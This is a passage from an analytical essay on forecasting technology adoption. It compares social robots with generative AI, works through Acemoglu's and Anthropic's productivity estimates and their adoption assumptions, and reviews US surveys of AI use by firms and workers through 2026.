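| 30% | 18% | 15% |
| 60% | 36% | 38% |
| 90% | 54% | 78% |

After ten bad years, people who started out confident that a technology would be adopted can reasonably stay fairly confident, while sceptics become almost certain that it won't be, though both are using the same statistics on adoption lags correctly.

The estimate also depends on how quickly successful products take off. If only 10% of them did so within ten years, a 30% chance of success at launch would fall only to 28% after ten years of poor sales, because such a wait would be normal even for a future success. Kaplan's argument depends on successes being this slow, but data on household durables suggest that they take off faster. If 95% of successes take off within 27 years (also an invented figure), a 30% chance at launch falls to about 2% after 27 years without takeoff. Aibo's chance should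 be a little higher, since Sony had no model on sale for about 12 of those years, but 15 years on sale is still more than twice the post-war average time to takeoff.

Estimating p requires a list of attempts compiled before anyone knew their outcomes. *Appropriability and the timing of innovation* (Dechenaux, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2003) used such a list, the records of 805 attempts by private firms to commercialise inventions licensed from MIT between 1980 and 1996. The records include both the inventions that firms brought to market and the licences they gave up. Launching a product is easier than getting millions of people to use it, so the success rate of these attempts would overestimate p. No comparable register exists for home robots.

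### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

A forecaster might hope to avoid estimating p by watching the first few years of sales. In the logistic formula, use at time t is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes little:

**U(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − m))**

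Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

**ln U(t) ≈ r × t + (ln K − r × m)**

The early data give the line's slope, r, and its height, ln K − rm, but the height depends on two unknowns, the ceiling K and the midpoint m. Dividing the ceiling by ten and moving the midpoint ln(10)/r years earlier produces the same line. With r = 0.6, that shift is 3.8 years, which is why the two hypothetical products with ceilings of 80% and 8% looked almost the same after two years.

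The ceiling does affect early growth, because actual use falls below the exponential by a fraction U/K. When 1.7% of households own a product, the shortfall is about 2% if the ceiling is 80%, and 21% if it is 8%. No sales survey would detect the first shortfall, but one might detect the second if earlier growth was steady enough to extrapolate. Continued exponential growth is therefore some evidence against a very low ceiling, but it is little help in telling a 30% ceiling from an 80% one.

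*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes on marketing research, makes a similar criticism of the classic model of sales growth. The model needs sales data up to the peak to give stable estimates, and by then it is no longer needed.

Griliches could estimate ceilings because he had nearly complete adoption curves and could compare them with profits. By 1959, hybrids made up close to 100% of the corn that farmers planted in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because the seed paid for itself only on better or irrigated land. A forecaster in 1940 would have learned more about western Kansas from its corn yields than from Iowa's adoption curve. For a home robot, the equivalent evidence would be how many households get enough out of it to justify the price.

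Ceilings can also move, and Griliches expected them to change with better hybrids or a better market for corn. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model each technology as growing logistically toward a ceiling that rises when related technologies are further developed. By that logic, better language models could raise the ceiling for companion robots. But ceilings in the model can only rise, so it can't represent a related technology that takes customers away, as smart speakers probably did to Jibo.

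The logistic shape is only approximate. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow it once the data include how heavily each adopter uses them. Griliches later wrote that time was essentially exogenous in the curve from his corn study, meaning that the curve describes how use rises over time without explaining why.

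### Product, category or technique

Both p and G depend on the reference class, and a social robot belongs to several. Pepper can be classed as a product, as part of the category of social robots, or as an application of speech recognition. Jibo also used speech recognition, which spread widely in phones and smart speakers while the robots failed.

A forecaster in 2015 could have correctly predicted that talking machines would spread in homes and still have been badly wrong about Pepper. It would have been just as easy to see Jibo close in 2018 and wrongly conclude that people don't want to talk to machines at home, when smart speakers were already selling in the millions.

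The starting date also depends on the class. Jibo had about a year on the market. Social robots have had 27 years since the first Aibo, and researchers were working on speech recognition decades before that. An earlier starting date can make the same slow sales look hopeless instead of normal, so advocates and critics can each choose the date that supports their case.

In Fink and colleagues' analysis, the technology accounts for 58% of the variation in adoption lags and the country for 28%. A forecaster doesn't know the typical lag of a new technology and has to estimate it entirely from older technologies that seem similar, so the choice of those technologies matters a great deal.

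Forecasters should choose a reference class that fits their question. An investor in Jibo needed the record of individual consumer gadgets, including failures. A company making microphones or speech software needed the record of techniques, since it could benefit from any successful product that used them. Forecasters should also write down the class before looking up how its members turned out, because "household robots" count as a success only if the class includes vacuums.

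### Many attempts at one technology

People who expect AI to spread widely can object that it is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and keep improving, like electricity, so companies will try many products based on it. If each of 20 products has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. After the first one fails, the chance that at least one of the other 19 succeeds is still 86%. By this reasoning, Pepper's failure is almost no evidence about the techniques inside it.

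The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the products fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that people want this kind of product at all. If they do, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and if they don't, every attempt fails. One failure then lowers the chance that people want it from 50% to 44%, and six in a row lower it to 21%. Jibo's bad timing was specific to Jibo, but interest faded in trials with different robots in different countries, so later companion robots probably share that risk. That risk doesn't apply to a speech recogniser that takes dictation for a doctor.

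The objection is therefore strong for a technique with many unrelated uses and weaker for a category in which every product is sold for the same purpose. People were buying electricity for lighting while factory owners were still working out how to use motors. Companies also made many attempts to sell personal computers. Bayus and colleagues report that new firms kept entering the market between 1974 and 1982 despite low sales, while prices fell by about 20% a year. Companion robots are getting more attempts too, as Casio and Sharp are still entering the market, but most of these products are again sold as company.

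Historians also tend to label something a "general-purpose technology" after it has spread, as they did with electricity and the computer. A forecaster who wants to use this class to estimate p for something new needs a longer list of all the technologies that people once expected to transform every industry, including the ones that disappointed.

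## How economic models of AI assume adoption

Economists who forecast AI's effect on output have no completed adoption curve for AI to work from, so they take a figure from a study of costs, assume that everyone will use AI within ten years, or publish a very wide range. Two well-known forecasts use the same basic formula but differ by a factor of about 16, and much of the gap comes from their assumptions about adoption.

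### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known cautious forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, which for this purpose comes down to one multiplication:

**gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP affected × average cost saving**

Acemoglu calculated the share of GDP in two steps. Other researchers had used GPT-4 to rate how far AI could do each task in a US government database of occupations. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and found that exposed tasks account for 20% of pay. He then assumed that AI would be profitable in 23% of this work, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.

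For the cost saving, he averaged two experiments in which AI sped up work by 40% and 14%. That gave a saving of 27% on labour. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The forecast is therefore

**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066**

or 0.66% over ten years, in total and not per year. He lowered it to 0.53% by assuming that AI saves only about a quarter as much on tasks with no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing or advising.

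Those figures are from 2024, but Acemoglu's estimates have hardly changed since. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The adoption assumption is that firms will use AI for 23% of exposed work, which cuts the estimated gain by more than three quarters. If firms used AI for all exposed work, the same formula would give a gain of 2.88%. Acemoglu writes that raising the share of tasks affected is the only change that would make a sizable difference to his result.

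### Where the 23% comes from

Acemoglu took the figure from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, not chatbots. The researchers identified 420 tasks that consist of looking at something, such as checking a product for defects. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost, and compared that cost with the wages the system would replace over five years.

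One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did it could save about $14,000 a year. A custom system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $2.87 million before any spending on data or computing, and would save about $65,000 in salaries. To break even, 44 such bakeries would have to share one system. Even with free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, 11 would have to share it.

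Before leasing a Pepper, a shop needed to compare the robot's cost with the wages the robot would save. Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for vision tasks in American businesses outside farming, and found that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of the wages that firms spend on such tasks.

Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of those businesses' pay, and Acemoglu applied the result to work that accounts for 20%. He concedes this is "not an innocuous step" and explains that he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI.

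He also describes the 23% as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at "today's costs" and attached no date. The share grows as costs fall. If the cost of a system halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be under half in 2042.

Firms often don't buy things that would pay for themselves. Svanberg and colleagues point to inertia and resistance from workers, and cite a sales blogger's figure that sellers of business software close as few as 20% of their deals. So the 23% is closer to an upper limit on adoption at 2023 prices than to an actual adoption rate.

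Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, predicts that automation will come in two phases. Firms will first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, causing significant disruption. The roll-out will then slow for a long period, until new business models or much lower costs make the remaining tasks worth automating. This pattern differs from the usual S-curve, so a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the first phase could badly misjudge the second.

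### One system per firm, or one for everybody

The share of work worth automating depends heavily on how many firms can split the cost of a system. Svanberg and colleagues found that this share would rise from 23% to 88% if each task had a single system serving the whole economy.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026), by several of the same researchers, redoes the analysis for firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to their staff. This is often the cheapest choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should stop paying for accuracy once the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves.

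Li and colleagues find that automation would replace 10.8% of the labour cost of vision tasks if each firm had to build its own system, and 99.6% if one system served the whole economy. In the first case, full automation accounts for only 2.4 of the 10.8 percentage points, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing because most firms are small.

The table puts each share into Acemoglu's formula and leaves his other numbers alone.

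| Assumption about the system | Share of exposed work | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own (Li and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0.31% |
| Each firm builds its own (Svanberg and colleagues) | 23% | 0.66% |
| Each firm builds its own, with minimal costs (Svanberg and colleagues) | 49% | 1.41% |
| One system for the economy (Svanberg and colleagues) | 88% | 2.53% |
| One system for the economy (Li and colleagues) | 99.6% | 2.87% |

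The gain varies ninefold across the rows, although the AI can do the same tasks in each. In the first two rows, the newer figure is less than half the older one, even though it allows for partial automation, which should make more tasks worth automating. The figures differ partly because Li and colleagues count only the labour that a system replaces, while Svanberg and colleagues count all the pay for any task worth automating. Li and colleagues also use new cost estimates and a new survey. Whatever the reason for the gap, the number behind Acemoglu's forecast is not very stable.

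A company that subscribes to a chatbot shares the cost of developing it with millions of other customers, so the lower rows seem a better guide to generative AI than the upper ones. Svanberg and colleagues agreed that language skills carry over between settings better than vision does, but they still expected many firms to need a specially trained model, for example one that knows their products. They also doubted that shared systems would spread fast. In their simulations, if the market each system serves grew by 20% a year, significant automation would happen within a decade, but at 5% a year automation would take several decades to reach its full potential.

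### Anthropic's universal adoption

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, based its estimate on how people used AI instead of on exposure. Its researchers took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The tasks averaged about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI had cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to occupations, assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample, and added up the results with the same theorem Acemoglu used.

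Anthropic estimates that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, about equal to the entire growth rate since 2019, and 1.08 points a year to growth in total factor productivity. Both figures assume that everyone in the American economy adopts today's AI for every task in the sample over ten years. Anthropic says the estimate "isn't a prediction of the future", partly because it leaves out the rate of adoption.

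In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate from 1.8 points to about 1.0 to account for tasks at which Claude fails (Anthropic, 2026). When businesses send requests through their own software, Claude succeeds about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of the time on tasks of five hours or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* also reports these rates. The data predate stronger models, so the success rates are probably higher now.

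Anthropic's original forecast of 1.08 points a year is about 16 times Acemoglu's 0.066. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two, attributes this gap to a disagreement about "what AI actually does when people use it", but the forecasts also differ in how much they assume people use it. Acemoglu assumes that firms use AI for 23% of exposed work, while Anthropic assumes that they use it for all of it, which accounts for a factor of 4.3. The remaining factor of 3.8 comes from everything else, including the much larger time savings that Claude estimated.

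Anthropic's correction for failures brings the two forecasts closer still. One point of labour productivity is about 0.6 points of total factor productivity, and 23% of that is 0.14 points a year, roughly twice Acemoglu's figure. The forecasts therefore differ most on adoption, which neither Acemoglu nor Anthropic had measured.

### Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and forecasts of full automation

People still quote the large forecasts from 2023. As Acemoglu summarises them, Goldman Sachs predicted a 7% rise in global GDP and an extra 1.5% a year of US productivity growth over ten years, while the McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation to add up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Goldman's annual productivity figure is 23 times Acemoglu's, although it refers to a broader measure of productivity.

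A separate McKinsey report from the same year did estimate adoption, putting it between 4% and 55%. Svanberg and colleagues knew of no other work on AI exposure that had estimated it, but they complained that the range was too imprecise to support any conclusion. In Acemoglu's formula, it gives a gain of 0.12% to 1.6%. The width of the range reflects McKinsey's uncertainty, though, and a forecaster who picks one number from the middle doesn't know any more than McKinsey did.

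Other economists' forecasts are much higher. Acemoglu cites a 2024 forecast by Korinek and Suh whose baseline case has GDP doubling within ten years. They also consider a case with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all human tasks, in which growth is up to 300%. Acemoglu partly agrees. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near.

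Adoption would still be uncertain after AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to deploy those machines.

The 69 years between the two dates are longer than the 45-year average lag that economists found for 15 historical technologies. But the historical average covers only the time until a technology first reaches a country, while full automation comes only when the last job is automated, so the gap could be long even if most work were automated quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

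The 2023 survey asked AI researchers, who know more about the technology than about how firms buy it. The gap between forecast capability and forecast deployment was wider in the previous survey, at 104 years, so respondents had moved their deployment forecasts earlier by more than their capability forecasts. Prediction markets now put AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years.

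### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | Horizon | Exposure | Share adopted | Lag | Ceiling | Resulting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 10 years | 20% of pay | 23% of exposed work | none | none beyond the 23% | 0.66% in total |
| Acemoglu's update in Lichtenberg, 2026 | 10 years | – | about 5% of all tasks | – | – | 0.55% in total |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 10 years | – | – | – | – | 1.5% a year |
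| McKinsey, 2023 | about 10 years | – | 4% to 55% | – | – | up to 1.5 to 3.4 points of GDP growth a year |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 10 years | tasks seen in Claude conversations | 100% | 10 years | 100% | 1.8 points a year |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 10 years | the same | 100%, less failures | 10 years | 100% | about 1.0 point a year |

A dash marks a figure with no firm source. Acemoglu's gains are for total factor productivity, Anthropic's are for labour productivity and McKinsey's are for GDP. The McKinsey row combines the adoption range from one report with the growth figure from another.

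Neither Acemoglu nor Anthropic models the shape of the adoption curve. Acemoglu's estimate requires only the share of work affected by year ten, and Anthropic spreads the total evenly over ten years.

### A sensitivity example

Putting a logistic curve into the formula shows how much the shape matters. Suppose that exposure is 20% and the cost saving is 14.4%, as in Acemoglu's forecast. The adoption numbers here are invented: the ceiling is 50% of exposed work, the growth rate is 0.4 a year, and the midpoint m varies from year 5 to year 15. The gain by year t is then

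**gain(t) = 0.20 × 0.144 × 0.50 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − m)))**

| Midpoint | Gain by year 10, ceiling 50% | Gain by year 10, ceiling 25% | Gain by year 20, ceiling 50% | Gain by year 20, ceiling 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1.27% | 0.63% | 1.44% | 0.72% |
| Year 10 | 0.72% | 0.36% | 1.41% | 0.71% |
| Year 15 | 0.17% | 0.09% | 1.27% | 0.63% |

Moving the midpoint from year 5 to year 15 cuts the gain at year 10 by a factor of more than seven, while halving the ceiling cuts it by a factor of two. A forecaster with a ten-year horizon should therefore worry mostly about the lag. By year 20, the midpoint hardly matters, but halving the ceiling still halves the gain.

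Acemoglu's 0.66% corresponds to using AI for 23% of exposed work in year 10, which fits more than one of these futures. If the ceiling is 50%, the midpoint comes a little after year 10, and the gain then doubles by year 20. If the ceiling is 25%, the midpoint comes just before year 4, and growth is almost over by year 10. An investor or a government would want to know which to expect, but couldn't work it out from a single ten-year total.

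### Four questions from the robot record

The history of social robots suggests four questions to ask about an adoption assumption:

- Has anyone tested the capability under the buyer's conditions?
- Does the gain exceed the full cost of use?
- Does the forecast count continued use?
- Does it allow for a low ceiling?

Acemoglu discusses three experiments, only one of which tested AI under the conditions buyers face. Freelance programmers who all built the same simple web server worked 56% faster with AI, and white-collar workers did short writing exercises 40% faster. Staff at a real customer service company resolved customers' problems only 14% faster. Acemoglu left out the programming experiment because the task was so well defined. Had he also left out the writing experiment, his forecast would have been 0.34%. AI helped least in the real workplace, much as Pepper did better on a stage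 than at a restaurant door. But the experiments used different tools and tasks, so the setting may not explain the whole drop, and all three tools are now very old.

Anthropic's conversations come from people doing tasks of their own choosing, which is much closer to normal use. But people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, as Anthropic acknowledges, so its success rates may be too high for work in general. The time savings are also Claude's estimates, not measurements. When Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times of 1,000 software tasks, the correlation was 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This makes Claude's estimates for software more credible, but it is weaker evidence about its estimates for law or teaching.

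Svanberg and colleagues give the best account of the full cost of using AI, including engineering, data, retraining and maintenance. But they assume that a system as accurate as a worker brings the same benefit, and that a firm can separate the task from the rest of the job. Under the same assumptions, Pepper's monthly fee looked low, but the robot took over none of the staff's work at Ganeza or in Fujieda.

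Acemoglu uses the profitability screen to choose the tasks but doesn't use the costs behind it to calculate the productivity gain. He treats faster work in the experiments as a cost saving, without subtracting what a firm pays for the AI. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, point out that when automation advances gradually, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Any gain comes later, as the machine gets cheaper or better. Acemoglu applies the same 14.4% cost saving to every task that passes the screen, whether AI does it for 99% of the old cost or for 10%. His figure could therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many tasks only just pass.

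Anthropic leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI, the saving is 80%. A hypothetical 20 minutes of checking would reduce it to 58%.

None of these forecasts includes a rate at which users quit. The closest substitute is the five-year life that Svanberg and colleagues give each system, which they took from the official depreciation rate for custom software. That rate measures how quickly software loses value, which can differ from how quickly firms abandon it. In the bakery example, if everyone abandoned the system after two years, covering the cost of building and maintaining it would take 80 bakeries instead of 44. The Nikkei survey of Pepper customers suggests that early abandonment is a realistic risk for a new kind of machine, though perhaps a smaller one for software that a firm can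 cancel at little cost.

Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that long-standing users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often than newer users, and interpreted this as learning. Some of the difference could also come from dropout, as with the rising ratings in the Karotz trial, if people who got poor results stopped using Claude. A forecaster who assumes that everybody will eventually use Claude as well as today's long-standing users would be assuming that the dropouts would behave like those who stayed.

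The forecasts differ most on whether adoption could level off at a low ceiling. Acemoglu's forecast allows for this, with AI affecting less than 5% of the economy, and McKinsey's range goes down to 4%. Anthropic assumes that adoption reaches 100% for every task in its sample and zero for all others. Li and colleagues are the most useful on this point because they link the ceiling to how many firms share one system, which a forecaster can observe.

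### The modellers' defence

Economists can reasonably reply that they are not forecasting sales of a single product. A model that screens out unprofitable uses well would have excluded most of the intended uses of social robots. An economy-wide estimate also averages over thousands of tasks, so a few failures hardly affect it.

The averaging argument is correct if tasks are adopted independently of one another and are equally important. Acemoglu counts 4,089 tasks as exposed to AI. If each had a 23% chance of adoption, the share adopted would almost certainly fall between 21.7% and 24.3%. The productivity gain would range from about 0.62% to 0.70%, and a failure as complete as Pepper's in one task would make no visible difference.

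But the tasks, like the social robots, aren't independent. The estimates for them rely on the same assumptions about engineering costs, whether firms can pool systems, and how much checking the output needs. If one of these assumptions is wrong, it is wrong for thousands of tasks at once, and averaging across them doesn't remove the error. In the study by Svanberg and colleagues, changing the cost assumptions alone accounts for the difference between 23% and 49%.

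The screen is a better defence, and it has some support from past data. Svanberg and colleagues report that their measures explain 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between 2010 and 2020, compared with less than 3% for most earlier measures of exposure. This support is modest and indirect, because people become unemployed for many reasons other than being replaced by a camera. To test the screen directly, researchers would have to list the tasks that pass it, wait a few years, and count the firms that had automated them and kept the system running.

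Optimists object instead that Acemoglu leaves out the most important effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises both his omissions and the numbers he uses for the effects he includes. Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity: automating tasks, helping people with tasks, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. He also leaves out faster scientific progress, because in 2024 he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. AI's progress in research since then makes that judgement look too cautious, though a discovery still has to become a product that people use before it raises output.

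The record of social robots is little help in assessing this objection, because the robots were offered for existing purposes, such as greeting customers or keeping someone company. Nobody can check a profitability screen on tasks that don't exist yet.

### Why productivity statistics can't settle it yet

Economists already disagree about whether AI's effects are visible in American economic data. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of them in employment, productivity or inflation. Slok was unsure whether there was a J-curve, in which a new technology takes time to raise measured productivity because firms first spend money and effort on reorganising. Acemoglu cites earlier research in which the flat part of the J-curve lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies, so his own ten-year forecast could be too high.

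Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has long studied information technology, drew the opposite conclusion from a revision to the jobs figures. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, which implies more output per worker. Alex Imas had earlier found no effect in the aggregate statistics, but in the March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he sees signs of AI in the latest upward revision.

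These revisions are large compared with some of the effects economists are looking for. The jobs revision removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25% of the American total, which raised measured output per worker by about the same percentage. That is nearly four times the gain Acemoglu expects from AI in a year, so if he is right, economists will not be able to detect that gain in statistics of this kind.

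An extra 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, as Anthropic estimates, would be hard to miss only if it arrived evenly. On the invented adoption curve with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint in year 10, AI adds less than 0.03% to productivity in the third year and about 0.14% in the tenth. A few flat years at the start could therefore be followed by a large effect or by no large effect at all. Direct measures of how much people use AI, including hours of use, should distinguish the two sooner.

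## Surveys of how fast generative AI is being used

Surveys now measure AI use in the United States directly, but their results differ. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys, which found that at the end of 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used some kind of AI. Much of the gap arises because the surveys count different things, but some of it is harder to explain.

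### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business gets it about every 12 weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the share had risen to about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

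In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the words "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported share jumped to about 17%, so joining the two series makes AI use appear to almost double within weeks. No single correction can make the two series comparable, because the jump differed between industries. Allen puts it at 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where AI is probably more common in the office than on the production line.

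Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page, collects the Bureau's results under the broader question:

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 9 August 2026 | 22.4% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026, after another rewording | 25.0% |

The Bureau reworded its question again on 19 October 2026. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that people formerly called it AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. The share of firms reporting use fell to 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and then rose to 25.0%, so the name seems to have made little difference.

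Growth has sped up. The share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May and by 5.1 points in the next 22. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* described AI use as having hovered between 17% and 20% since December. That was accurate, but the share passed 20% within months. Similarly, a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, but Willison's updated chart shows use among firms with at least 250 employees climbing from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

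Firms have become good at predicting their use of AI a few months ahead. TechInformed describes a comparison by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

### Workers, computers and the internet

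The best American data on individuals come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. They copy many questions from the government's labour force survey, so they can check their sample against official figures. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 33.3% of employed adults used generative AI for their job in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that 54.6% of adults were using it for any purpose by 2025.

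Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) also compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. Generative AI had spread as fast as the PC at work, and faster than either the PC or the internet when use at home was included. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that 20% of people used a PC three years after its introduction, while nearly 40% used generative AI after less than two years.

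How much faster AI has spread than the PC depends on the starting date used for the PC. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) dates the first mass-market PC to 1981. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses 1977, which makes PC adoption look slower and AI's lead larger.

Price affects the comparison between AI and PC adoption more than the date does. A family had to buy a computer before using it at home, but anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot, so the overall comparison is roughly between buying a PC and trying a chatbot. At work, where employers paid for the computers, AI's lead over the PC disappears.

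Other surveys of workers give somewhat higher totals. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI at some point in a year but only 28% used it daily or weekly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives 55% for March, from a household survey with questions about 11 specific tasks. The list probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten, such as looking up technical help.

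### Why firms, workers and executives give different answers

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of the jobs. In a hypothetical economy with one firm of 1,000 workers and 99 firms of ten, if the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 59% of all workers. If half of their staff use it personally, 29% of all workers are users. A survey of firms would correctly report 18%, a survey of executives weighted by employment 59%, and a survey of workers 29%.

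Allen thinks differences of this kind are the biggest reason for the gap between the real surveys, but the Census Bureau's own weighted figure suggests that they explain less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting by employment raises the share of firms using AI from 18% to 32%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, weighted the same way and carried out at almost the same time, gave 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

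Only 10 to 11% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. If all of their firms did, the unweighted 18% would still rise only to 29%. Respondents may also think the Census question refers to substantial use, because for two years it did. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Businesses had a similar reason to be seen with Pepper.

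The people who fill in the Census form also seem to miss some of their colleagues' use of AI. Bonney and colleagues find that firms where workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers use generative AI themselves. Both figures can be right only if every employee of those firms uses it and nobody else does. Part of the mismatch may arise because a business survey leaves out government workers, but some of it probably comes from staff who use AI without telling their managers.

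Spending data give another estimate of adoption. Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" did so in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) more carefully gives the figure as 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data, which cover more than 85,000. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm, since the Census Bureau found a rate of about 24% in the same month. However, Ramp's measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

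| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Allen) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Workers whose employer uses language models (Allen) | November 2025 | 54% |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 56% |
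| Workers whose employer uses any AI (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey's respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI (Benaich) | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. A company that wants to sell software to small shops should use the first row, and could lose a lot of money if it used the last row.

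### Hours and tasks

All these measures count a person who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as a programmer who uses it all day. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Averaged over users and non-users, that is two and a half hours of work with AI and 52 minutes saved in a 40-hour week.

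*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) measures time savings by asking people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. The lowest answer is "less than 1 additional hour", so workers who lost time overall, for example by correcting a chatbot's mistakes, cannot report the loss. Savings rose from 1.4% of work hours at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in early 2026, then barely changed in the next quarter.

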